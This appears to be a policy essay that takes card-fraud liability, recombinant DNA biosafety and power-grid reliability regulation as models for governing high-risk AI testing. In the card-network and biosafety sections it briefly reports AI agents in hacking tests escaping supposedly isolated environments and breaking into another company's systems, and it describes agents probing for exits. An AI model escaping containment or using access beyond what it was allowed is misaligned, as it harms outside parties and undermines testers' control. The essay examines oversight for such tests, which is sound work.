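Banks that issued cards had normally paid for counterfeit card fraud in American shops. From 1 October 2015, the merchant paid if the card had a chip but the shop had not installed a chip reader. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. The card networks had announced the change in 2011 and 2012, and gave petrol stations until October 2020. Merchants could keep their old readers, but then had to pay for the fraud that new ones would have stopped.

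Merchants responded by switching to chips, and chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person card payments by value in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had switched to chips and by 62% at all merchants.

Debit card data covering a longer period show much less improvement. In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the economist Fumiko Hayashi calculated counterfeit fraud as a share of in-person spending. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) reports 8.0 cents for 2023. Visa's figures cover fewer years and measure total losses, while Hayashi's cover only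 debit cards, mostly from large banks, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

Cards also kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal can put stolen data on a counterfeit card with a deliberately broken chip, and the card reader may then use the stripe instead. Counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in Australia and France in 2021. Fraud with lost and stolen cards also rose in the United States, where the big networks did not require a PIN, although many other countries did.

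Chips may have pushed some fraud online, but the rate of online debit fraud was rising before the new rule. Federal Reserve estimates in RegReport's *Growth of fraud expanding within payments system outpacing growth of payments* (2018) show in-person card fraud falling from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. But people were also buying more online, and Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found no sudden jump in the rate of online debit fraud. On the big networks, that rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than 2 cents in the next two years.

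The rule changed who paid for fraud. By 2021, merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud on the big networks, while the banks that issued the cards were losing 4.3 cents.

### Who wrote the rules and who paid

In March 2016 two Florida shops, a grocer and a liquor store, sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. They said that in nine months they had received 220 chargebacks (disputed payments that they had to refund), 212 of them because of the new rule. They accused the networks of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to shift liability in the same month under nearly identical rules. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, an account by the merchants' lawyers at Robbins LLP, adds that some merchants bought chip readers but had to pay anyway because they couldn't get them certified in time.

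The networks settled for $231.7 million, including $119.7 million from Visa, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. A judge gave final approval in April 2026. The court never decided whether the networks had broken the law, but AI companies that adopt identical liability rules together could face similar lawsuits.

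The complaint applies to much of card security. The brands write the rules, while merchants pay for the equipment, the assessments and most of the penalties. Ropes & Gray suggested that regulators should scrutinize the brands more closely, because they had delayed chips for years and then chose signatures over the safer PIN. The criticism is fair, and the situation it describes comes close to capture. But merchants also needed some pressure, because when a shop leaks card numbers, banks have to replace the cards.

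### Who could play the card network's part for AI

American law limits what most cardholders lose to fraud. The limit for a debit card is $50 if the customer reports its loss within two business days. Much of the remaining loss fell on banks, so they wanted merchants to be careful. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no one played the banks' role. An AI equivalent of the card network would need to control something that testers cannot easily do without, and have a financial or legal reason to care about harm to outsiders.

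Frontier developers already have this kind of contractual power over outside testers, as Anthropic's conditions for testing its unreleased models show. But no one has such power over the developers' own tests.

Cloud providers could extend enforcement by contract to AI testing. They rent out the computers on which many tests run, and their contracts could require customers to isolate those tests and allow the provider to cut off any test that attacks someone else's systems. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models or have invested in companies that do, and a developer can run tests in its own data centres. A provider would also hesitate to cut off one of its biggest customers, as Visa evidently hesitated with Heartland.

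An insurer that covered harm to outsiders would have a more direct interest in containment. It could charge more for tests with internet access or refuse to cover them without live monitoring. But a rich developer could go without insurance unless a law or a major customer required it. Insurers would also have few past accidents to base their prices on.

Large business customers could demand proof of safe testing before they buy a model, but they have less reason to examine that proof closely because a careless test mostly harms others. A bank, for example, may accept any certificate that satisfies its lawyers. Government buyers are more promising because they have a duty to the public. They could require shared evaluation practices in their contracts and insist on choosing the assessor. Their power would be limited when they needed a particular model more than its developer needed the sale.

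Any of these buyers or suppliers could also copy the chip rule and make a tester pay a victim's costs if the tester had allowed internet access without a written reason. This would depend less on yearly certificates, but it would require knowing whose test caused the damage. Card networks can trace a disputed payment to the shop that took it. Hugging Face had no comparable record, so the rule would need reliable logs and a way to trace an agent's traffic back to the tester.

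## Genetic engineering laboratories: containment rules written by scientists

Biologists wrote rules for genetic engineering before it had hurt anyone, whereas nuclear operators and card networks wrote theirs after accidents and thefts had cost them money. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some planned to put genes from animal viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and their colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. These rules are the closest precedent for high-risk AI evaluations because they cover experiments in which the thing being studied could escape the laboratory.

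### From a pause to a city law

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying genetic engineering experiments. The committee couldn't enforce the request, but scientists seem to have complied. The pause was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work and nobody was yet selling anything made with it.

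Some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed to resume most of the work under containment and to keep deferring a few experiments. Scientists were to build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. The participants expected their first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning.

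The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines on this basis in June 1976. That summer, Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council halted the riskier work and asked a panel of residents to study it. After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, the panel recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. In February 1977 the council made these requirements law for every laboratory in the city, including those without federal money.

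Congress considered several national bills in the late 1970s but passed none. Many scientists lobbied against them, and the feared dangers had not appeared. Cambridge has since become one of the world's largest centres for biotechnology companies, so the ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### Matching containment to the hazard

The Asilomar scheme had four levels of containment, plus a category of experiments that no existing laboratory could do safely.

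| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Entry for laboratory staff only, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
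| High | Making a very harmful bacterium resistant to another antibiotic | Air locks, a shower at every exit, treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None that the participants considered adequate |

The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the physical one failed. Berg and colleagues thought the bacteria could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them. The current NIH guidelines still combine four levels of physical containment with rules for certifying weakened organisms.

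As evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe, NIH relaxed the guidelines several times and exempted many routine experiments. The early strictness therefore inconvenienced biologists for a few years. AI testers can't count on being able to relax their rules in the same way, because newer models are usually better at hacking.

### What a biosafety committee does

Every institution under the guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee. Before risky work starts, the process is roughly this:

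1. The lead researcher assesses the risk, proposes a containment level and submits a plan.
2. The committee makes its own assessment and looks at the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training.
3. It approves the plan, rejects it or asks for stricter containment. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH's approval.
4. Once the work is under way, the committee reviews accidents and any changes that affect the risk.

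For some lower-risk experiments, the researcher only has to notify the committee. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers who can't tell which category applies to register the experiment anyway. AI testers could usefully adopt the same practice so that doubtful cases still get reviewed.

A committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and nobody may vote on their own project. But most members are colleagues of the people they review, and the institution that appoints them wants the research to go ahead.

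The best-known evidence on how committees behave comes from the Sunshine Project, a small group that opposed biological weapons. In 2004 it asked committees for their meeting minutes. Fewer than 5% of 439 committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

The survey measured openness much better than safety. A press account on a campaign site, GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), explains that the survey group's director, Edward Hammond, had judged 218 university committees by how they responded to his request for minutes. A careful committee that ignored him could therefore have been rated below a careless one that sent tidy minutes. NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. After a number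 of queries about public access, NIH had already tried to clear up the confusion in a May 2004 memo, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). Still, a committee that could not produce minutes may not have been meeting.

CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a summary of a Stanford talk, also reports "serious ongoing problems", citing four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions. NIH was slow to require more openness. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), the requirement that institutions post minutes publicly covers only meetings held since June 2025.

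### Enforcement through grants

NIH can enforce its guidelines because compliance is a condition of its grants. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires an organisation that receives NIH money for this kind of research to follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects with other funders. One careless laboratory can therefore endanger funding for the whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to watch their researchers.

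A company without federal money faces no such threat. NIH has invited private firms to comply voluntarily, and some have set up committees. GAO's *Role of Biosafety Committees* includes a May 1987 survey of committee chairs that covered the private sector, but the survey could not show how many firms had no committee, and nobody was responsible for finding out.

### Licensed laboratories and the lapses of 2014

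Congress took a stricter approach to especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, which are listed as "select agents". Under a 2002 law, any laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the government, whoever funds it. Inspectors visit, the FBI screens staff, and violators can face fines or prison. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the programme. According to APHL's *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, the programme takes some of its guidance from the NIH guidelines, so rules that scientists first wrote for themselves now help inspectors apply a statute.

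Licensing did not prevent three embarrassing lapses at federal laboratories, which came to light in the summer of 2014:

- A CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories in the belief that the bacteria were dead. It had not properly checked, and dozens of staff may have been exposed.
- Government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox, decades old, in a storage room on NIH's own campus.
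- The CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and shipped it to the Agriculture Department.

Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The CDC helped run the licensing programme and NIH wrote the guidelines, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the lapses. The anthrax lapse closely resembles the accidents at Irregular, where the testers believed they had sealed the network. In both cases people relied on a barrier that nobody had tested. The smallpox vials exposed a different weakness, which is that inspectors working from a register won't look for something everyone has forgotten.

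The licensing law also applies only to laboratories that hold something on the list. The Sunshine Project complained that no government source recorded where all the high-containment laboratories were. Pearson (2007) urged Congress to license every laboratory at the top two containment levels and require them all to report accidents, but Congress has not done so.

### New rules since 2025

Universities had prepared for a stricter policy on dangerous pathogen research that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping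 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat and that could seriously damage society. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might qualify. If it might, a single independent body reviews the proposal before an agency can fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. This is a good check on people who classify their own work, and AI testing has nothing like it. An institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of new grants over a false declaration. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the law that lets the government recover triple damages from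 those who defraud it.

The 2026 policy still leaves a gap for institutions without federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. These institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal funding later. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on privately funded research and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps, but the 2026 policy leaves further measures for a working group to explore. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out a similar gap in new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which cover federal grantees but would need an act of Congress to reach everyone else.

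Scientists disagree about the ban. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will weaken outbreak preparation. Even some supporters of tighter rules think the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Some vagueness was probably unavoidable once officials replaced a list of pathogens with a judgement about risk. A list is clear but misses anything new, and an AI standard that named particular models or tests would go out of date within months.

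NIH has separately been rewriting its guidelines. It announced the review in September 2025, when it called the existing framework "nearly 50 years" old (NIH, 2025), and published a draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on 19 August 2026. The draft would extend the rules beyond genetic engineering to cover most biological hazards to people, and would apply them to every institution that receives any NIH money. It would also let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk work, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn.

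The draft's rules on accidents are particularly relevant to AI. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within about 24 hours, send a full report within 30 days, and eventually post every incident report on a public website. They could also report near-misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless there had been an infection or a release. INPO keeps nearly everything private so that people will speak candidly. NIH's proposal seems better balanced, because it protects candour about near-misses while the public still learns about actual accidents.

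### Sorting three AI tests

Under NIH's draft, a risk assessment considers the organism, what the researchers will do with it, and any genetic changes. For an AI evaluation, the equivalents are the model's abilities, the task and tools, and any changes such as switching off filters. Applied to three common tests of a capable model, this gives roughly the following:

| Test | Hazard | Approval before it starts | Containment |
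|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with no tools | Low, since the model can only produce text | One reviewer | Ordinary security, and limits on who sees dangerous answers |
| Hacking test in isolation, with filters off | High | A full committee | No outside connection, a check of the seal before each run, live monitoring |
| The same hacking test with internet access | Equally high | A full committee and an outside body | Access to named sites only, live monitoring, a person ready to stop the run |

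The two hacking tests involve the same hazard, but internet access weakens the containment. Under NIH's draft, a committee must get NIH's approval before using weaker containment for the most dangerous groups of pathogens. Under a similar rule, an AI tester would need outside approval for internet access, which AISI granted itself.

Approval would also have to expire. NIH's draft allows three years, which is far too long for AI, but a fresh review for each new model would probably have made AISI reconsider the access it had allowed weaker models. That review would not have prevented the accidents at Irregular, because a committee would have approved a plan for an isolated test in good faith, so somebody also has to test the network.

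### A pathogen does not look for the exit

A virus can leak through a torn glove or a broken filter, but it does not search for one. A filter that stops particles of a certain size keeps working however many viruses the laboratory tests. An AI agent in a hacking test, however, tries one route after another, and OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The fact that containment held one model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold the next. Anthropic's rule that the model should first look for weaknesses under supervision partly addresses this, but it works only if the model finds the weaknesses and the tester notices.

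Testers also can't copy the biologists' second barrier. A geneticist can often learn what a gene does by putting it in a weakened bacterium, but a tester measuring how well a model can hack has to use the model with its full capabilities.

A leak would usually infect laboratory workers first, so they have a personal reason to follow the rules. An AI tester whose agent breaks into another company's systems is in no physical danger and may not even notice the break-in. An AI committee would therefore need to check compliance more closely than a biosafety committee, which can rely to some extent on researchers' fear of infection.

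Speed is a smaller problem. Developers want results within days, but a committee may take weeks to meet. Delegating approval of routine tests would help, and the committee could approve a standard set-up once for each model instead of reviewing every run.

Funding is harder to replace. Frontier developers mostly spend private money, so they could decline rules attached to research grants, as private biotechnology firms could. A government that wanted to bind them would have to offer contracts they valued or, as Cambridge did, pass a law.

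## The North American power grid: from voluntary standards to law

The NIH guidelines bind only institutions that take federal money, and Congress has never extended them to everyone else. American electricity companies ran the high-voltage network under voluntary rules for almost four decades. In 2005, however, Congress passed a law that let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity and gas that cross state lines, make such rules binding on every company that owns, runs or uses the network. The industry still drafts the rules and votes on them, but FERC decides whether they take effect.

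### Four decades of voluntary rules

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload and shut off. One company's mistake can therefore black out cities hundreds of miles away. On 9 November 1965, a failure of this kind cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

In 1967 a bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the electric utilities. The bill failed, but on 1 June 1968 the utilities founded their own council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of its standards, credits the failed bill with prompting the industry to act. Having formed the council themselves, the utilities could choose its powers, and they gave it very few. NERC published guides on planning and running the grid, and its members agreed to follow them. After a blackout in New York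 City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards too, but the government never did.

In 1992 NERC's board stated for the first time that compliance with its standards should be mandatory. Most utilities had been monopolies that could charge their customers for careful maintenance and spare capacity. As regulators opened the electricity business to competition, a company that spent money on keeping the wider grid stable risked losing sales to one that didn't. In 1997 a panel appointed by NERC and a Department of Energy task force both recommended an independent organisation with the power to enforce standards, and concluded that only Congress could create it. FERC later described NERC as "a proponent of legislation", which is an unusual position for an industry body because its own members would pay the fines.

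Some standards became binding before Congress acted. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, several western utilities signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, much as merchants accept the card networks' penalties by contract. Ontario made NERC's policies legally binding in May 2002.

The US Senate passed a reliability bill in June 2000, but the House did not take it up. Few politicians objected to the reliability provisions. The provisions' popularity may even have delayed them, because the sponsors of much larger energy bills included them to attract votes, and those bills stalled over unrelated disputes such as oil drilling in Alaska.

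### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, and parts of the United States did not get it back for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The blackout began in northern Ohio, on lines belonging to FirstEnergy, which also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room failed without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of the company's main lines touched trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. Smaller lines took on the extra load and began to fail. Just before 4:06 another main line switched off automatically, and within minutes the failure had spread to New York and Ontario.

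Bad luck did not cause the blackout. Investigators ruled out missing power plants as a direct cause, although Davis-Besse was still closed. Just before the first main line failed, the grid complied with NERC's operating policies and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults. FirstEnergy then failed to return its system to a safe state within the 30 minutes NERC allowed, and didn't warn its neighbours.

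NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* that "either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place." Both were true. NERC identified seven violations of its policies, four by FirstEnergy and three involving the organisations that coordinated the grid across the region. NERC's standards also contained no specific requirements for trimming trees, even though untrimmed trees were the common cause of the three line failures.

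The task force also found that regional audits varied widely in quality and that a utility that failed one did not have to fix the problem. NERC and the industry had known that some standards were too vague, but had been slow to improve them. The task force blamed NERC's members at least as much as NERC itself, because the members voted on the standards and decided how much auditing to support.

Ontario's binding rules did not protect it from the 2003 blackout, which was caused partly by power lines touching trees in Ohio. A province or state can regulate its own utilities, but it also depends on those of its neighbours. The task force's first recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress took more than a year to respond. A bill that included the reliability provisions had failed in the Senate in November 2003, largely because of a dispute over legal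 protection for makers of a petrol additive. The provisions became law in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005.

### How the industry and FERC share the work

The act's reliability section, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, requires FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006 and supervises it much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the bodies that police stockbrokers.

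NERC has to be independent of the companies it regulates, while giving them fair representation. The law spreads NERC's costs among electricity customers, so a utility that dislikes an audit can't cut NERC's funding by refusing to pay dues.

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. If NERC's standards committee accepts the request, a team made up mostly of industry engineers writes a draft and takes comments. Ten classes of voters, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies, then vote on the draft. The classes normally carry equal weight, and the draft needs a two-thirds majority. Weighting votes by class would have made the steel companies' tactic in the conduit vote less effective. But companies that produce, carry or trade electricity fill more than half the classes, so the industry can still block a standard if most of it is opposed.

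FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it cannot rewrite it. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on a standard's effect on competition. That exception addresses the danger seen in the boiler and conduit cases, where companies used standard-setting against their competitors.

FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject and set a deadline. NERC's rules now let its board adopt a standard that FERC has ordered even if industry voters reject it, so the industry can't defeat an order by its vote alone.

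NERC leaves most of the auditing to regional bodies, originally eight and now six. When one of them fines a company, NERC sends the case to FERC, which can change or cancel the fine. FERC can also investigate and fine companies itself. Neither NERC nor FERC can order anyone to build a new power station or line.

### The first binding standards and the fines

FERC approved the first mandatory standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June. Its order, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed and required significant improvements to 56 of those 83. Approving standards with known defects made the useful parts binding while NERC worked on the rest. Companies had already been following many of the standards voluntarily, so few had to start from nothing.

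The maximum fine was $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Actual fines have been much smaller than the maximum allows. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty for a 2008 blackout that affected about a million customers. A cascading failure in Arizona and southern California in 2011 led to several penalties, including a $16 million settlement with the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which both helped coordinate the western grid and enforced NERC's standards there. The council and its successor were to spend most of that money on improvements.

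NERC's largest fine, excluding those that FERC negotiated, was probably the $10 million it announced in 2019 for 127 violations of security standards. NERC withheld the company's name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, which took in about $24.5 billion a year, or more than the fine every four hours.

Recent penalties are smaller:

- In January 2025, FERC upheld a $150,000 penalty for misstating how much power equipment could safely carry, as Mann (2025), in *FERC Upholds $150K Penalty for Facility Misratings*, reported. NERC listed 22 similar violations that month.
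- In October 2025, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 to settle an investigation into whether it had broken NERC's rules on data access and the submission of information, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*.
- In early 2026, FERC approved settlements totalling $180,000 with the utility AEP and a company called Springdale, partly over the relays that disconnect faulty equipment. Mann (2026), in *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties*, covered the case.

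RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*, a collection of news summaries, also reports a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy. The regional body claimed that Entergy's staff ignored several high-priority warnings and that some customers lost power after one of them.

These fines are unlikely to deter a large utility, but a company that fails an audit now also has to fix the problem, which it didn't before 2007. That requirement may matter more than the fine. Outsiders can't easily check whether security fixes work. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept penalty notices for violations of the cybersecurity and physical security standards confidential so that attackers can't learn from them. Regulators of AI hacking tests would also have to decide whether to publish such details, because an account of how an agent escaped would help others reproduce the escape.

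### One standard from draft to enforcement

The system can work quickly when FERC insists. On 16 April 2013, at least one attacker with a rifle fired more than 100 rounds at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The shots disabled 17 large transformers and did about $15 million of damage, but operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout. The attack drew little national attention until February 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time of the attack, feared it might be a rehearsal for something bigger.

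The resulting standard moved through the system as follows:

- **7 March 2014:** FERC ordered NERC to file a physical security standard within 90 days.
- **March to May:** NERC shortened the usual comment periods. A team wrote the standard and the industry approved it in a ballot.
- **23 May:** NERC filed the standard, 13 days early.
- **20 November:** FERC approved it, but told NERC to deal with the word "widespread". The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", and FERC worried that owners might use the word to leave some out.
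- **1 October 2015:** The standard became enforceable, nearly 19 months after FERC's order.

The standard requires an owner to identify its critical substations and have an outside party check the list. The owner must then assess the threats to each site and write a security plan, which another outside party reviews. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, the standard doesn't specify any form of protection, such as walls or cameras. FERC had also proposed letting government agencies add substations to an owner's list, but dropped the idea after utilities objected.

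In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. FERC asked NERC to study whether the standard covered enough sites. In April 2023, NERC concluded that the criteria did not need broadening, because the standard exists to prevent failures that spread across the grid, not every local blackout. That is a defensible reading of the law, but it does little for places like Moore County. NERC had drafted the standard in under three months, partly by leaving the hardest decisions to the owners.

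### Twelve years for frozen power plants

Cold weather had already caused much more harm than rifle fire. In early February 2011, equipment froze at power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and Texas's grid operator cut power to about 3.2 million customers in rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC investigated together and found that plants in Texas had failed in much the same way in December 1989. Regulators had recommended winter precautions after the 1989 failures but had not made them mandatory, and many owners had let them lapse.

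NERC then published another voluntary guideline. FERC could have ordered a binding standard, as it did after Metcalf, but didn't. More plants failed in the South during a cold spell in January 2018, and the following year FERC and NERC staff recommended a binding standard. NERC was still working on it in February 2021, when a much worse storm reached Texas. The grid operator had to cut 20,000 megawatts of demand at the worst point, five times as much as in 2011. Millions of people lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

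FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards that August. They required owners to prepare winter plans and train their staff, but set no temperature that a plant had to withstand. Owners did not have to comply until April 2023, and in December 2022 a storm forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers as well. In February 2023 FERC approved a stricter standard, which required plants to be able to run at the extreme temperatures expected at their sites but let owners declare that technical or commercial constraints prevented them from complying. FERC thought this exception was too vague and made NERC tighten it. Revisions followed in 2024 and 2025.

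| | Attacks on substations | Frozen power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the problem | April 2013 | February 2011, after a similar failure in 1989 |
| FERC's order to write a first standard | March 2014 | None before the 2021 storm |
| FERC's approval of a first standard | November 2014 | August 2021 |
| First binding requirements in force | October 2015 | April 2023 |
| Time from event to binding rule | About two and a half years | About twelve years |

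FERC's deadline explains much of the difference, but not why FERC set one for substations and left cold weather to NERC. Cost probably played a part. Most substation owners are monopolies, and their regulators usually let them charge customers for approved security measures. Power plants in Texas compete on price, so an owner that pays for insulation and heaters may not recover the money. The substation rule also covered only a limited number of critical sites, whereas a cold-weather rule affected power plants across the country. And the shooting looked like a threat to national security, so senators pressed FERC to act, while a freeze could seem like a local problem.

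Frozen equipment at power plants was the largest single cause of the failures in the 2021 disaster, and FERC had the authority to deal with it. That authority over reliability standards extends to Texas, even though FERC mostly does not regulate electricity sales there. A standard adopted promptly would not have prevented the whole disaster, because frozen gas wells and pipelines also left some plants without fuel, and the 2005 act covers the power grid but not the gas industry.

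Some evidence suggests that the new rules help. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) describes a joint review in which FERC and NERC credited better preparation and transfers of power between regions for avoiding planned blackouts in early 2026. But the two bodies were reviewing their own system, and no two storms are alike. Texas also passed its own winter preparation law in 2021, so the federal standards can't be given all the credit there.

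### Slow drafts and too much paper

FERC has often complained about NERC's pace. In 2007 it approved NERC's first binding standard on trimming trees but ordered improvements. It approved the rewritten version only in March 2013, almost ten years after the blackout that trees in Ohio had started. By 2010 FERC had found that NERC was carrying out some FERC orders too slowly or not at all. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, also describes FERC's proposals to send back one standard, overturn NERC's interpretation of another, and redefine which parts of the grid the standards covered. The article treats this as a sign that FERC was losing confidence in self-regulation, though its author had represented utilities on some of the same issues.

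Critics also argue that companies spend too much effort on proving compliance and too little on reliability. Before the standards became binding, the task force had already called them "frequently administrative and technical rather than results-oriented". In February 2026, FERC (2026) sought comments on extending the paperwork requirements for the standards that protect the grid from cyberattack. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, FERC estimates that this paperwork takes companies 833,369 hours a year and costs them $64.4 million. Those hours equal the work of roughly 400 full-time employees, which is modest for an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly sales.

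The total cost of compliance matters less than the work it takes staff away from. If the engineer who best understands a control room spends a week collecting screenshots for an auditor, the control room may be less safe that week. NERC has responded by handling low-risk violations through a shorter process, in which the company fixes the problem and usually pays no penalty. This seems sensible as long as the regional bodies can tell which violations are low-risk. That may be hard to judge in advance, since FirstEnergy's untrimmed trees might well have looked minor in July 2003, a month before they contributed to the blackout.

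### Do operators know the grid best?

The industry replies to both complaints that grid operators know things FERC's staff do not. A badly written rule could cause a blackout, for example by making plants disconnect when they should keep running. Conditions also vary by region, so a winter precaution that makes sense in Minnesota may waste money in Florida. Engineers who have helped write a rule probably understand it better and resent it less. Congress accepted much of this argument when it told FERC to give due weight to NERC's expertise and did not let FERC write standards itself.

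The industry's expertise is a good reason to let it draft rules, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to have them. FirstEnergy operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron every day, yet the task force found that it had not done the studies needed to understand how vulnerable the area was. Texas power companies knew their plants could freeze but lacked a strong enough financial reason to prepare, and more expertise would not have given them one.

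FERC's power to order a standard largely deals with this problem. FERC can decide that a danger needs a rule and set a deadline, then leave the details to engineers. But this works only if FERC uses the power. Between 2011 and 2021, it had the legal authority to require winter precautions at power plants but did not do so.

### Data centres, and a grid-style body for AI tests

NERC is now writing rules for the data centres that train and run AI models. Some large computing sites have cut their demand abruptly when the voltage dipped, which can unbalance the grid. In March 2026 NERC said it would file a first set of standards by the end of the year. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made 31 December a binding deadline, because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC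 also told NERC to revise its criteria for registering companies so that the standards could apply to data centres. NERC plans further standards in 2027 and must give FERC a work plan for them by 1 March.

Shared evaluation practices have no such deadline. No public body could hold OpenAI to a date for the talks it promised, or order a rule on internet access, for example, if those talks stalled. A body with powers like FERC's could do both, but it would have to work faster. Even the Metcalf standard took nearly 19 months from order to enforcement, and testers would be working with much stronger models after a delay that long. An AI body would probably need to issue temporary rules within weeks and improve them later, much as FERC approved 56 imperfect standards in 2007.

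A register of AI testers would also be hard to make complete. Power plants and transmission lines are large and hard to hide, but a small firm can run a hacking test on rented computers, and a regulator might not know the firm exists until something goes wrong. A rule could start with frontier developers and require them to report every outside tester they use.

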